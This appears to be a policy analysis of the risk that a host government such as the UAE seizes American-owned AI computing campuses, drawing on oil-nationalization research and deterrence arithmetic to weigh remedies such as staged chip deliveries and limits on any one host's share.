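### Prices and the temptation to seize

Governments tend to nationalize oil companies when oil is expensive, as Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), a study of nationalizations from 1960 to 2006. They also found more nationalizations where political institutions were weak. In an earlier version, which they summarized for VoxEU, they counted 73 nationalizations up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s. The pattern held when they compared each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences between countries,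 such as geography, cannot explain it.

A government may seize an oil company when the price of oil spikes, even though a tax that rose with the price would capture much of the windfall and still leave the company a reason to invest. The government is both a party to the tax agreement and its enforcer, so it will keep the agreement only while the future revenue from an efficient company is worth more than the company's assets are worth today. A price spike raises what it would gain by seizing the assets now more than it raises the future revenue.

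For an AI campus, the price of computing power is the equivalent of the oil price. A chip shortage would raise the host's gain from seizure (G). If the host expected the shortage to last, it would also raise the value of the future chips the host would lose (C). A short, severe shortage could therefore create a greater risk of seizure than a long one.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, estimated how much these factors matter. He studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and recorded when each government set up a majority state-owned oil company.

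| Change | Estimated chance of nationalization in a given year |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from its usual level to three standard deviations above it | From about 1% to 4% |
| Country goes from full democracy to full autocracy | From less than 1% to 3% |
| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | From 1% to just under 5% |

A 1% risk each year adds up to about 10% over a decade. A 4% risk adds up to 34%, although oil prices rarely stay high enough to keep the risk at 4% for that long.

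Mahdavi used OPEC membership as a rough sign that a government resented the foreigners' share of the profits. He also compared Iran with Saudi Arabia. From 1930 to 1950, Britain consistently took more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the United States split the profit from Saudi oil almost equally. Iran nationalized in 1951, when oil was cheap, and Saudi Arabia waited until 1974. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but Mahdavi sensibly advises oil companies to offer the host government better terms before it demands them.

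Tomz and Wright (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Sovereign Theft*. In one version, a host honors a contract in good times only if its share of the project's output is at least e^(−P), where P is the value of staying on good terms with investors. The host needs 37% of the output if P is 1, and 61% if P is 0.5. The model treats the project as the host's only income, so these percentages do not apply to the UAE. But the weaker the penalties for seizure, the more the host has to receive when the project does well. A campus contract could therefore give G42 more than its fifth of the computing power whenever prices rose above an agreed level.

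According to FREE Policy Briefs, oil companies also responded to a rise in expropriations by backloading their contracts, so that more of the host's benefits come later. A campus built in phases has a similar effect, because a host that seizes the first phase loses the next.

Mahdavi's measure corresponds only loosely to seizure. Canada counts as a nationalizer because it created Petro-Canada in 1975, but few campus owners would worry if a government created a similar state company. His model also put Uganda's chance of nationalizing in 2012 at 0.28%, and Uganda nationalized that year. The estimates are more useful for showing which conditions raise the risk than for predicting what any one government will do.

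### Does one seizure encourage another?

Mahdavi found that a country was more likely to nationalize in the years after others had done so. The effect was strongest after one year and faded after about four. He thinks each nationalization made retaliation against the next less likely. Governments may also have copied each other, as Brazil's did in the 1930s, when its energy commission cited Bolivia and Argentina as examples to follow.

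If Mahdavi is right, the first seizure of an AI campus would matter for far more than the value of the site, because every other host would revise its estimates of pA, pC and pS after seeing how Washington responded. Washington would then have a reason to punish the first offender more severely than the lost campus alone would justify, and a host that understood this would take the threat more seriously.

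Other investors might also punish the host without any order from Washington, though Tomz and Wright's data on expropriations of foreign companies and defaults on foreign debt from 1929 to 2004 give some reason to doubt it. If cheating one kind of investor ruined a government's reputation with all of them, it would make sense to cheat them all at once. But defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, and expropriations in the 1970s. The penalties may therefore have been narrow, so that a government that seized a mine could still borrow from foreign banks.

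Tomz and Wright also give another explanation. Foreigners had more of their money in companies in the 1970s and more in loans in the 1980s, so governments may just have taken whatever was there. The same countries also tended both to expropriate and to default, though usually at different times. Of the 95 countries in their table that defaulted, 60 also expropriated foreign property, compared with 14 of the 67 that never defaulted. A link this strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 samples.

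India and Malaysia, which have few American assets per person to freeze, are among the 14. Kenya did both. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy in the table, so the data provide almost no evidence about the main hosts. Tomz and Wright also looked only at countries with American direct investment, and they counted forced renegotiation and purchases at a fair price as expropriation.

Economists disagree about whether investors can punish a government for a seizure by staying away. Investors who lost nothing in the seizure may move in. Tomz and Wright think the threat is stronger when a project needs scarce skills or parts that only a few foreign companies can supply, especially if the project needs them continually. AI chips meet this condition unusually well, because the US government controls exports by both Nvidia and AMD.

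### Rulers with long horizons

A ruler who expects to be in power for decades will bear more of the cost of a seizure than one who expects to lose power soon. Suppose that taking a campus brings $70 billion at once and costs the country $10 billion a year for ten years, and that the ruler cares only about losses while he is in power. If he has a 95% chance of surviving each year, he expects to bear $76 billion of the losses, so he leaves the campus alone. If his chance is 75%, he expects to bear only $28 billion, so he seizes it.

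The evidence broadly fits this reasoning. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment* (Li 2009) examined 63 developing countries from 1960 to 1990. Autocrats were least likely to expropriate when they had been in power for a long time and faced strong political constraints. Democracies were most likely to expropriate when leaders changed often and faced few constraints. However, time in power is an imperfect measure of how much longer a ruler expects to stay there. An 85-year-old king may have ruled for 30 years and expect to rule for only two more.

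Gulf monarchs have long tenures but face few legislative constraints. *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (Wilson and Wright 2015) found that autocracies with legislatures were less likely to nationalize oil, but the Saudi and Emirati assemblies mainly give advice. Mahdavi's results also suggest that autocracy raises the risk of nationalization overall. Saudi Arabia's stable monarchy took over Aramco in the 1970s, though it acted gradually and paid compensation. A ruler's long horizon may therefore affect how he takes foreign property more than whether he takes it.

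Wealth has mixed effects on the risk of expropriation. Tomz and Wright distinguish between expropriation out of desperation, when a government is short of money, and expropriation out of opportunism, when there is the most to take. Rulers who dislike risk are more likely to expropriate out of desperation, and those who tolerate it are more likely to do so out of opportunism. Gulf states have large savings, so they have little reason to seize a campus out of desperation. But savings do not protect against opportunism, and expropriations were most common during the commodity boom of the 1970s.

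The savings also make a Gulf state less dependent on new foreign investment than most countries in these samples. If investors stayed away, it could pay for many projects itself with the savings that Washington could not freeze.

Legal protections may deter expropriation less than investors hope. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a Bank of Canada paper, studies expropriations from 1990 to 2014. It reports that stronger protections for foreign investors were associated with more expropriation in countries with a reputation for severe corruption, but not elsewhere. The paper attributes this to illicit deals with investors, which can lead to expropriation. If a campus deal appeared to have enriched officials, a later government would have an excuse to cancel it.

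### Do business ties protect investors?

*Under One Roof* (Johns and Wellhausen, 2016) is the closest test of the hostage idea. It argues that a foreign company gains allies by doing business with other companies in the host country. Its suppliers would lose sales if the government seized it, so they have a reason to lobby against the seizure. The protection is weaker if the company divides its purchases among many suppliers, because each is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others.

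One study first looked at 94 arbitration cases that American companies filed against 38 governments from 2002 to 2012. Governments whose economies had closer supply-chain links with American companies faced fewer cases relative to the amount of American investment. The evidence is weak, because the link was statistically significant in three of four tests and only at the 10% level, which chance alone would reach one time in ten. The models explained just 2–3% of the variation between countries.

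They then asked 703 people at American companies with operations in Russia how much they worried about the government reducing the value of their investments or taking them. Only 56 answered.

| Share of supplies bought from Russian companies | Companies | Average concern, from 1 (low) to 4 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.8 |
| 1–24% | 7 | 3.1 |
| 25–49% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 50–74% | 9 | 2.1 |
| 75% or more | 23 | 2.0 |

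Among companies that used Russian suppliers, those that bought the most from them worried the least. After Johns and Wellhausen adjusted for size, industry and other differences, the 1–24% group scored about 1.6 points higher on worry than the top group. But the top group had seven companies, and companies with no Russian suppliers worried least of all, perhaps because some had no suppliers anywhere. Companies that already feel safe may also be more willing to rely on local suppliers, though Johns and Wellhausen doubt that this explains their result.

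Their interviews in Azerbaijan make the mechanism more believable. Executives there said that BP's many local suppliers helped protect it from the government, while the Turkish power company Barmek had to sue the government for expropriation.

All these ties are inside the host country, whereas the hostages in the Gulf argument are Emirati assets in America and chips that have not yet left the factory. The study is therefore evidence for a different source of protection, which a campus may or may not have. An Emirati power company would lose little from a seizure unless the new operators ran the campus badly or shut it down, and so bought less electricity. G42, the most important local partner in Abu Dhabi, might even gain from a seizure.

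Another result from the Russian survey is more encouraging for campus owners. Companies worried less in industries where foreigners held at least half of the market, which Johns and Wellhausen took as a sign that the Russian state lacked the expertise to run the assets it seized. A host that relied on American engineers to run its AI systems would have a similar problem, though it would shrink each year as the host's own engineers gained experience.

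### Ties that a state expects to lose

Liberal theorists of international relations think that trade discourages war because war would interrupt it. Realists answer that a dependent state may fight to secure what it needs. Considerable evidence supports both claims, according to the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two claims in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). In his trade expectations theory, economic ties restrain a state only while it expects them to continue. If its leaders expect to lose access to vital goods, the same dependence can push them toward war before the state weakens.

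Copeland examined 40 cases of great-power crises and wars from 1790 to 1991 and concluded that 86.7% of them supported his theory. He also described a spiral in which each side tries to depend less on the other and so convinces the other that trade is about to shrink.

Copeland's theory matches Pauly's assurance dilemma, though his evidence comes from wars rather than sanctions. It also suggests that Emirati rulers who expected Washington to end chip exports in 2029 might want to seize the campus in 2028, before American companies could remove their machines. By his reasoning, a long and reliable promise of future chips would protect a campus better than a large shipment today.

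The political scientist Benjamin Fordham raised a serious objection to Copeland's book in a published debate (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, so he left out peaceful relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep that peace, his study would miss it. Fordham also thought that some of Copeland's cases rested on very thin evidence. He agreed, however, that leaders care about future trade, and argued that liberal theory had always implied this.

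Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, pointed out that wars depend on what leaders believe about future trade, and that Copeland does not adequately explain where these beliefs come from. He also doubted that trade is usually large enough to matter. In his own research on the years since the Second World War, fewer than 4% of pairs of states traded enough that losing that trade would greatly change the cost of a war.

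The problem of size is less serious for an AI campus. A host would lose far less by seizing one than by fighting a great power, so even a moderate economic loss could change its decision. Copeland's great powers could also try to conquer the resources they lacked, but the UAE could not get more Nvidia chips that way.

### The seizures that never happened

Large samples leave out deterred seizures just as individual cases do. As Johns and Wellhausen acknowledge, a contract that a government appears to have kept is hard to interpret. The government may have feared the consequences of breaking it, or may never have wanted to break it. Or it may have broken the contract, and the company settled privately or chose not to complain.

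This gap in the record can completely hide a strong deterrent. Suppose companies build 100 campuses in trustworthy countries without asking for hostages, and the hosts seize two. The companies also build 100 in less trustworthy countries, but only where the host has a great deal of money in the United States. Those hosts also seize two, but would have seized 20 without the hostages. A researcher comparing the two groups would find the same rate of seizure and might conclude that hostages do nothing, when they prevented 18 seizures.

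Studies can also overstate how well economic ties protect investors. Governments that never intended to seize anything may be the most willing to invest abroad and attract foreign suppliers. Their ties would then seem to protect investors even if the ties had no effect. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as income or democracy, but not for a ruler's private intentions.

The existence of foreign investment provides a little indirect evidence. Tomz and Wright observe that if governments could take foreign property without losing anything, they would always do it and nobody would invest abroad. Since people do invest abroad, something must restrain governments, but it could be the fear of losing future investment, a domestic court or a wish to keep the factory running well.

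Better evidence would come from cases where the value of the hostage assets changed for reasons unrelated to the host's intentions. If a financial crash wiped out half of a state's foreign assets, for example, researchers could check whether it then treated foreign companies worse. They would still have to separate the effect of losing the hostage from that of the government's sudden need for money. Archives can also reveal seizures that officials planned and abandoned, but governments may keep the files secret for decades.

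### From oil fields to AI campuses

Oil is useful for studying what tempts governments to seize property because oil fields are valuable and the price of oil changes often. It is a poor guide to what would happen after the seizure of an AI campus, because an oil field can produce for decades with hired contractors, while a campus needs a new generation of chips every few years. Tomz and Wright expect governments to gain less from seizing a project that needs repeated deliveries from its foreign owner, so the record for oil may overstate the risk to a campus that a host wants to keep at the frontier of AI. The record is a better guide to the risk from a host that would accept aging chips.

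A ruler may also want a campus for reasons that have little to do with profit. Tomz and Wright suggest that rulers can want control for its own sake when an asset has special strategic importance, but their models leave this motive out. If AI became essential to a country's army or police, a rise in the price of computing power might be a poor measure of how tempted its ruler is to seize a campus.

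No seizure of a large AI campus is known, but few have operated abroad long enough for this to be reassuring. If ten had each operated for two years, a yearly seizure risk of 14% per campus would still leave about a 5% chance of no seizures. The absence of seizures would therefore rule out only very high risks, and it would not show how hosts will behave when the campuses are much larger.

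## Does the balance shift once the host has a large stock of chips?

The Abu Dhabi campus is still too small to be worth seizing, and the host has good reason to wait for the rest of it. A campus of several gigawatts would give the host much more to take, and if construction were nearly over, the host would also have less reason to wait.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company that has not yet invested can choose among countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the profits or take the mine. Vernon thought governments at this stage ask, "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political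 Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) says that the company's assets become hostages.

The government's reasons for keeping the bargain can weaken even if both sides were sincere when they made it. The government offered good terms because it needed the company's money and skills, and it now needs them less.

Vernon had mines and oil fields in mind. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power mattered in manufacturing too, but it did not automatically pass to the host over time. A factory may depend on its parent company for new designs and parts long after it opens. In Mexico's car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign carmakers and lobbied for them.

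An AI campus is hard to move, like a mine, but it also needs new technology from abroad, like a factory. Its owner keeps some bargaining power as long as the host expects that technology to arrive.

### Why an investor starts small

Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, asked how a company should invest in a country where no court can protect it. In their model, the company decides each year how much to invest. The project's earnings then depend partly on chance, such as a change in prices. The host then takes either its agreed share or everything. If it takes everything, the company never invests there again.

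The host keeps the agreement as long as

t + αV ≥ r

where r is everything the project earned this year and t is the host's agreed share of it. V is the value of the shares the host expects from next year on, and α is how much it values a dollar next year compared with a dollar today.

The company's best plan is to invest less than the most profitable amount at first and promise the host most of its benefits later. As the later payments get closer, the host has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more. Investment rises until it reaches the most profitable amount or levels off below it, while the company's expected future profits decline. This is Vernon's pattern, but here it arises only because the host cannot commit itself to the agreement, and the host does not have to learn the business first.

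In an example from Thomas and Worrall's 1990 draft, the most profitable investment costs 25 a year and earns 50, in arbitrary units. The host can seize 50 once or receive up to 25 every year. The full investment is safe only if the host values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today.

The draft also considers equipment that lasts for several years, which means the host can seize everything the company has built up. There may then be a limit to how much equipment the company can safely keep in the country. Once it reaches that limit, it should invest only enough to replace what wears out.

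Thomas and Worrall assumed that the host's only penalty would be the loss of future investment, because companies could rarely count on help from their own governments. A Gulf host would also risk its American assets and American protection, so the model may understate how much a company could safely build there.

The assumption that the company never returns is too strong, because both sides could gain from a new deal after a seizure. If the host expects such a deal, the full investment is safe only if the host values a dollar next year at 71 cents or more, compared with 50 cents if it expects the company never to return. The harshest punishment that both sides would still be willing to carry out leaves a very patient host with two-thirds of the most it could have earned.

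### When the end is in sight

As Thomas and Worrall point out, a host that knew it was in the final year of a deal "would certainly expropriate," so no company would invest that year.

Suppose a host earns $15 billion a year from its deal with American companies and could gain $60 billion by seizing their campus. With ten years left in the deal, it would give up $150 billion by seizing the campus, so it waits. With three years left, it would give up only $45 billion, so it seizes the campus. The companies can work this out, so they would stop sending chips before the last three years began. But that would bring the end of the deal forward, so the host would want to act earlier. If both sides kept reasoning this way, the campus would be at risk of seizure in every year of the deal.

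Real relationships rarely have a known final year, which makes them more stable. If the deal has a 90% chance each year of continuing, the host can expect nine more years of benefits, worth $135 billion. If the chance is 75%, it can expect only three more, worth $45 billion, and it seizes the campus. Talk of a new export ban could therefore weaken the deterrent before Washington had broken any promise, because the host would think the deal less likely to continue.

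Assets already in the United States do not lose their deterrent value in this way. Washington could freeze a Gulf fund's office tower in New York as easily in the last year of a deal as in the first.

### How many gigawatts can the penalties protect?

In the invented example, the host's expected loss was $82 billion: $30 billion in assets, $32 billion in future chips and $20 billion in protection. To compare this loss with the gain from seizing a campus of a given size, suppose each gigawatt costs $40 billion to build.

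That is a reasonable round figure. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, puts the cost at up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives figures of $35 billion from the investment firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

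If half of the value survives a seizure, each gigawatt adds $20 billion to the host's gain (G). By another Epoch AI estimate, owning and running a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, so $20 billion would pay for a little over two years of computing at one gigawatt.

Deterrence fails once the host can seize more than 4.1 gigawatts of chips, the point at which its gain equals its expected loss. Seizing one gigawatt would bring it $20 billion, far less than that loss, while seizing five would bring it $100 billion.

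The limit falls if the host expects less value from future chips. If those chips lose half their value once building ends, they contribute $16 billion to the expected loss instead of $32 billion. The expected loss is then $66 billion and the limit is 3.3 gigawatts. If the host expects no more American chips whatever it does, the expected loss is $50 billion and the limit is 2.5 gigawatts.

| Share of value that survives seizure | Limit while building continues (GW) | Limit after building ends (GW) | Limit if no more chips are coming (GW) |
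|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The result depends heavily on the surviving share, which is a guess. Computing hardware makes up $30 billion of Epoch AI's $44 billion, and buildings, power equipment and other costs make up the rest. If the hardware lost all its value and everything else survived, the host would keep about a third of the total. A surviving share of one-half therefore requires the hardware to keep only about a quarter of its value.

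Ownership also matters, because the limits count only American-owned assets. If G42 owned a fifth of the campus, Americans would own the equivalent of four of the planned five gigawatts. Seizing their share would gain the host $80 billion, just under the expected loss while building continued but well above it afterward. If G42 owned all the buildings and power equipment, as it reportedly owns the Stargate UAE site, the host would gain only the hardware. At a quarter of its value, that would be about $7 billion per gigawatt, and the penalties would easily be enough to deter seizure of the whole campus.

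The value of computing power could also rise. If it doubled, each gigawatt would bring the host $40 billion. The threat to future chips would double as well, from $32 billion to $64 billion, but the host's American assets and protection would be worth the same as before. The total expected loss would therefore less than double, to $114 billion, and the limit would fall from 4.1 to about 2.9 gigawatts.

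### How aging chips reduce the temptation

Chips lose value while their owner still holds them, which limits how tempting a campus can become to seize. Foxconn's figures imply that the hardware for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $32 billion and loses $7.8 billion in value a year, so at that rate it would be worth nothing after about four years.

Suppose American companies add one gigawatt a year for five years, and everything they have installed loses a quarter of its remaining value each year. Buildings lose value more slowly than that, but using a single rate keeps the arithmetic simple.

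| Year | Host's gain if nothing ages ($ billion) | Host's gain with aging ($ billion) | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 82 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 82 |
| 3 | 60 | 46 | 82 |
| 4 | 80 | 55 | 82 |
| 5, building ends | 100 | 61 | 66 |
| 6 | 100 | 46 | 66 |

With aging, the host never does better by seizing the campus, though it comes close in year 5, when seizure would be the better choice if nothing aged.

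But companies replace old chips because their customers want the best ones. If they kept all five gigawatts up to date, the host's gain from a seizure would stay at $100 billion. The host would also have more future chips to lose, which might keep its expected loss at $82 billion, but that is still less than the gain. In this example, five gigawatts of chips are safe from seizure only if the owners let them become outdated.

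Old chips may also hold their value better than the table assumes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If that continues, even four-year-old chips will have plenty of users.

### A frozen stock in a growing world

If the host seized the campuses and was then cut off from new chips, its existing chips would keep running while everyone else bought new ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

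This figure measures sales, not the world's total stock of chips. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a host that starts with 5% of it and gets no new chips has 2% after one year and 0.8% after two.

A 5% share would be large for a small country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Epoch AI also estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, so 5% of them would need about 1.5 gigawatts.

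The host would fall behind even faster in its capacity to run AI agents. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a 5% share would fall to 1.1% within a year.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI saw some signs of this, though they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the host would still have 2.2% of it after two years.

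### Better software for old chips

Even as the host's share shrank, its chips could do more each year because AI software keeps improving. Epoch AI found that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of this decline comes from newer chips, which a host under a cutoff could not buy, but it might be able to get much of the new software.

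Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *The Epoch Brief* found in June that these open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI found that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. If American operators erased their models during a seizure, the host could replace them with open-weight models only months behind. Washington could not easily prevent this, since the best open-weight model for cyber tasks came from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

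The new software would let the host do more AI work, but it would do little to improve its position relative to others. If better software triples each chip's output every year, then two years after a seizure the campus does nine times as much work as it did at first. But the rest of the world has the software too, so the host still accounts for only 0.8% of the world's AI work. If the host gets each improvement four months late, its share is less than 0.6%.

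### A host that expects AI to decide national power

A ruler who believes that AI will determine within a few years which states are powerful would care much more about computing power over the next twelve months than about decades of trade. In Thomas and Worrall's model, such a host has a very low α, and promises of future benefits do little to restrain it.

Even a small increase in his chance of a very valuable outcome could lead the ruler to seize a campus. Seizing a two-gigawatt campus would bring the host an ordinary gain of $40 billion, less than half its expected loss. If the ruler thinks the seizure would also add five percentage points to his chance of an outcome worth $1 trillion to him, that adds $50 billion. The total gain of $90 billion exceeds the expected loss, so he seizes the campus.

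The aging of the seized chips would do little to deter a host leader who cares mainly about the short term. If the host's share of the world's computing power shrinks 2.5-fold each year, about 60% of the relative advantage it will ever get from the chips comes in the first year. A cutoff of new chips would do most of its damage after the period he cares about.

Such a ruler would have good reasons to hesitate. If the United States had 72% of the world's AI computing power and the host had 5%, the Americans would have 14 times as much. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that chips alone do not guarantee competitive models and that many of the countries buying them are short of skilled people. If AI did decide wars, the host would need a powerful protector more than ever, and Washington would have far more reason to respond harshly, perhaps with force.

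But a ruler might only want to be stronger than Iran, not the United States, and 5% of the world's computing power could be plenty for that. He might also offer the campus to China. It would raise China's share from 10% to 15%, so Beijing might compensate him for much of what Washington took away.

Fear of losing the chips could also lead the host to seize the campus, as Copeland's trade expectations theory suggests. If the American government thought AI was about to decide national power, it would want as many chips as possible under its own control, so the host might act before the Americans could take their chips home. The Americans might anticipate this and remove the chips even sooner.

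A 2025 Just Security article describes the aims of the UAE and Saudi Arabia as mainly economic, because they hope AI will transform their oil-dependent economies. That makes this case less likely for now. But the article also quotes an unnamed American official who said the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE. Chip deliveries have been slow since then, so this now looks unlikely. If it did happen, the UAE would have much more than a marginal share of the world's computing power at a time when its rulers might value it most.

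### Delivering the chips in stages

The standard remedy for the obsolescing bargain is for the investor to hold something back. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical companies built their projects in stages, even when this made less engineering and economic sense, so they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them. In 1981 Imperial Oil canceled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. It later resumed the project in six stages because, an executive said, it wanted to be sure "the incentives are still there."

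American companies could add capacity to an AI campus only as fast as the penalties for seizure could protect it. With the figures in the base example, they would stop expanding at about four gigawatts and then only replace old chips. They should avoid setting a date for the last delivery, since the host would then know when it would have no more deliveries to lose by seizing the campus.

They could also delay some of the host's benefits, a strategy that Thomas and Worrall's model supports. For example, American companies could promise to give G42 their chips after using them for four years. This would cost the companies relatively little, and if the host seized the campus, it would lose the chips that were due to replace the promised ones. In the early 1970s, companies and governments used similar "fade-in" agreements, which gradually transferred ownership to the host country.

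Staging is a weak deterrent against a ruler who thinks the next year will be decisive, because he would rather seize two gigawatts now than five later. Staging would still limit how much he could seize.

The July 2026 export rule makes staging harder for Washington because approved recipients in the UAE no longer need a license for each batch of chips. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department estimated that the rule would reduce license applications by about 50 a year across all the products it covers.

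The only remaining checkpoint is G42's April 2027 deadline to become an American company. The exact day is unclear because Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule that gives April 10 instead of April 6. The deadline applies to G42's own chips. The American companies' chips, which are the ones the host could seize, have no such deadline.

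Washington could restore staged deliveries by withdrawing the rule, but a sudden withdrawal might convince the host that the relationship was ending. American companies could also stage deliveries themselves, but a company that held back chips might lose its space on the campus to an American rival. An agreement between the two governments on the size and timing of each phase would avoid both problems, and would be easier to negotiate before most of the chips arrive.

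### Matching capacity in the United States

Just Security suggested requiring the large cloud companies to keep a large share of their AI chips in the United States, or releasing each batch of chips for the Gulf only after equal progress on American data centers. Its main concern was that building abroad would weaken the American industry.

More data centers in Texas would make losing the Abu Dhabi campus less damaging to American companies. That would give the host less leverage over them, although it could still take just as much. The host would also know that a president might then be more willing to impose penalties.

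The effect would be greater if the host paid for the American data centers. Suppose Emirati investors put $40 billion into new ones for every American gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. At a 20% chance of a freeze, this adds $8 billion to the host's expected loss, while the extra gigawatt adds $20 billion to its gain. The limit rises from 4.1 to 6.8 gigawatts, more than the whole planned campus. If the chance of a freeze were 50%, each new investment would fully offset the gain from the extra gigawatt.

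The UAE's existing promise to match its chip imports with American investments would have this effect only if the money is new and goes into assets that are hard to sell before a seizure, such as large data centers.

### Limiting any one host's share

Biden's abandoned AI diffusion rule would have let trusted American companies each install up to 7% of their computing power in any one of a large group of countries, including the Gulf states. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five had used their full allowance in the same country, that country would have hosted about 5% of the world's total.

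A percentage limit is most useful against a ruler who wants power relative to other states, and less useful against one who cares about money, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows. At the end of 2025, 5% of the power needed by the world's AI chips would have been about 1.5 gigawatts. If that total doubled every year, 5% would be 3 gigawatts a year later and 6 gigawatts after two years, well above the 4.1 gigawatts that the penalties could protect. A second limit, set in gigawatts, would deal with this problem.

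Dividing the chips among several sites or companies in the same country would help less. The host might find it harder to combine the chips for one huge AI model, but it could seize all the sites, and the United States can freeze the same assets only once.

A government that imposes its whole penalty at once may be unable to deter further seizures. A 1962 American law, the Hickenlooper Amendment, required the president to suspend aid to countries that took American property and did not meet their legal obligations within six months. Washington applied it to Sri Lanka in 1963, after Sri Lanka had nationalized some of the fuel distribution facilities owned by American oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the rest. According to Thomas and Worrall, it had nothing further to lose once the aid was gone. If a Gulf host seized one of several campuses, Washington might therefore do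 better to freeze only some of the host's assets and threaten to freeze the rest if it took another campus.

Spreading the chips over several countries would do more, because each host would face separate penalties. Five countries with one American gigawatt each would gain only $20 billion apiece by seizing it. If such a country had no American assets or protection to lose, but still expected to lose the same $32 billion from a chip cutoff, the threat of a cutoff alone would protect up to 1.6 gigawatts. Poorer hosts would probably expect fewer chips, so the threat would protect less capacity there. The companies would also have to build and guard more sites, and the Gulf's ability to fund and power very large ones would be less of an advantage.
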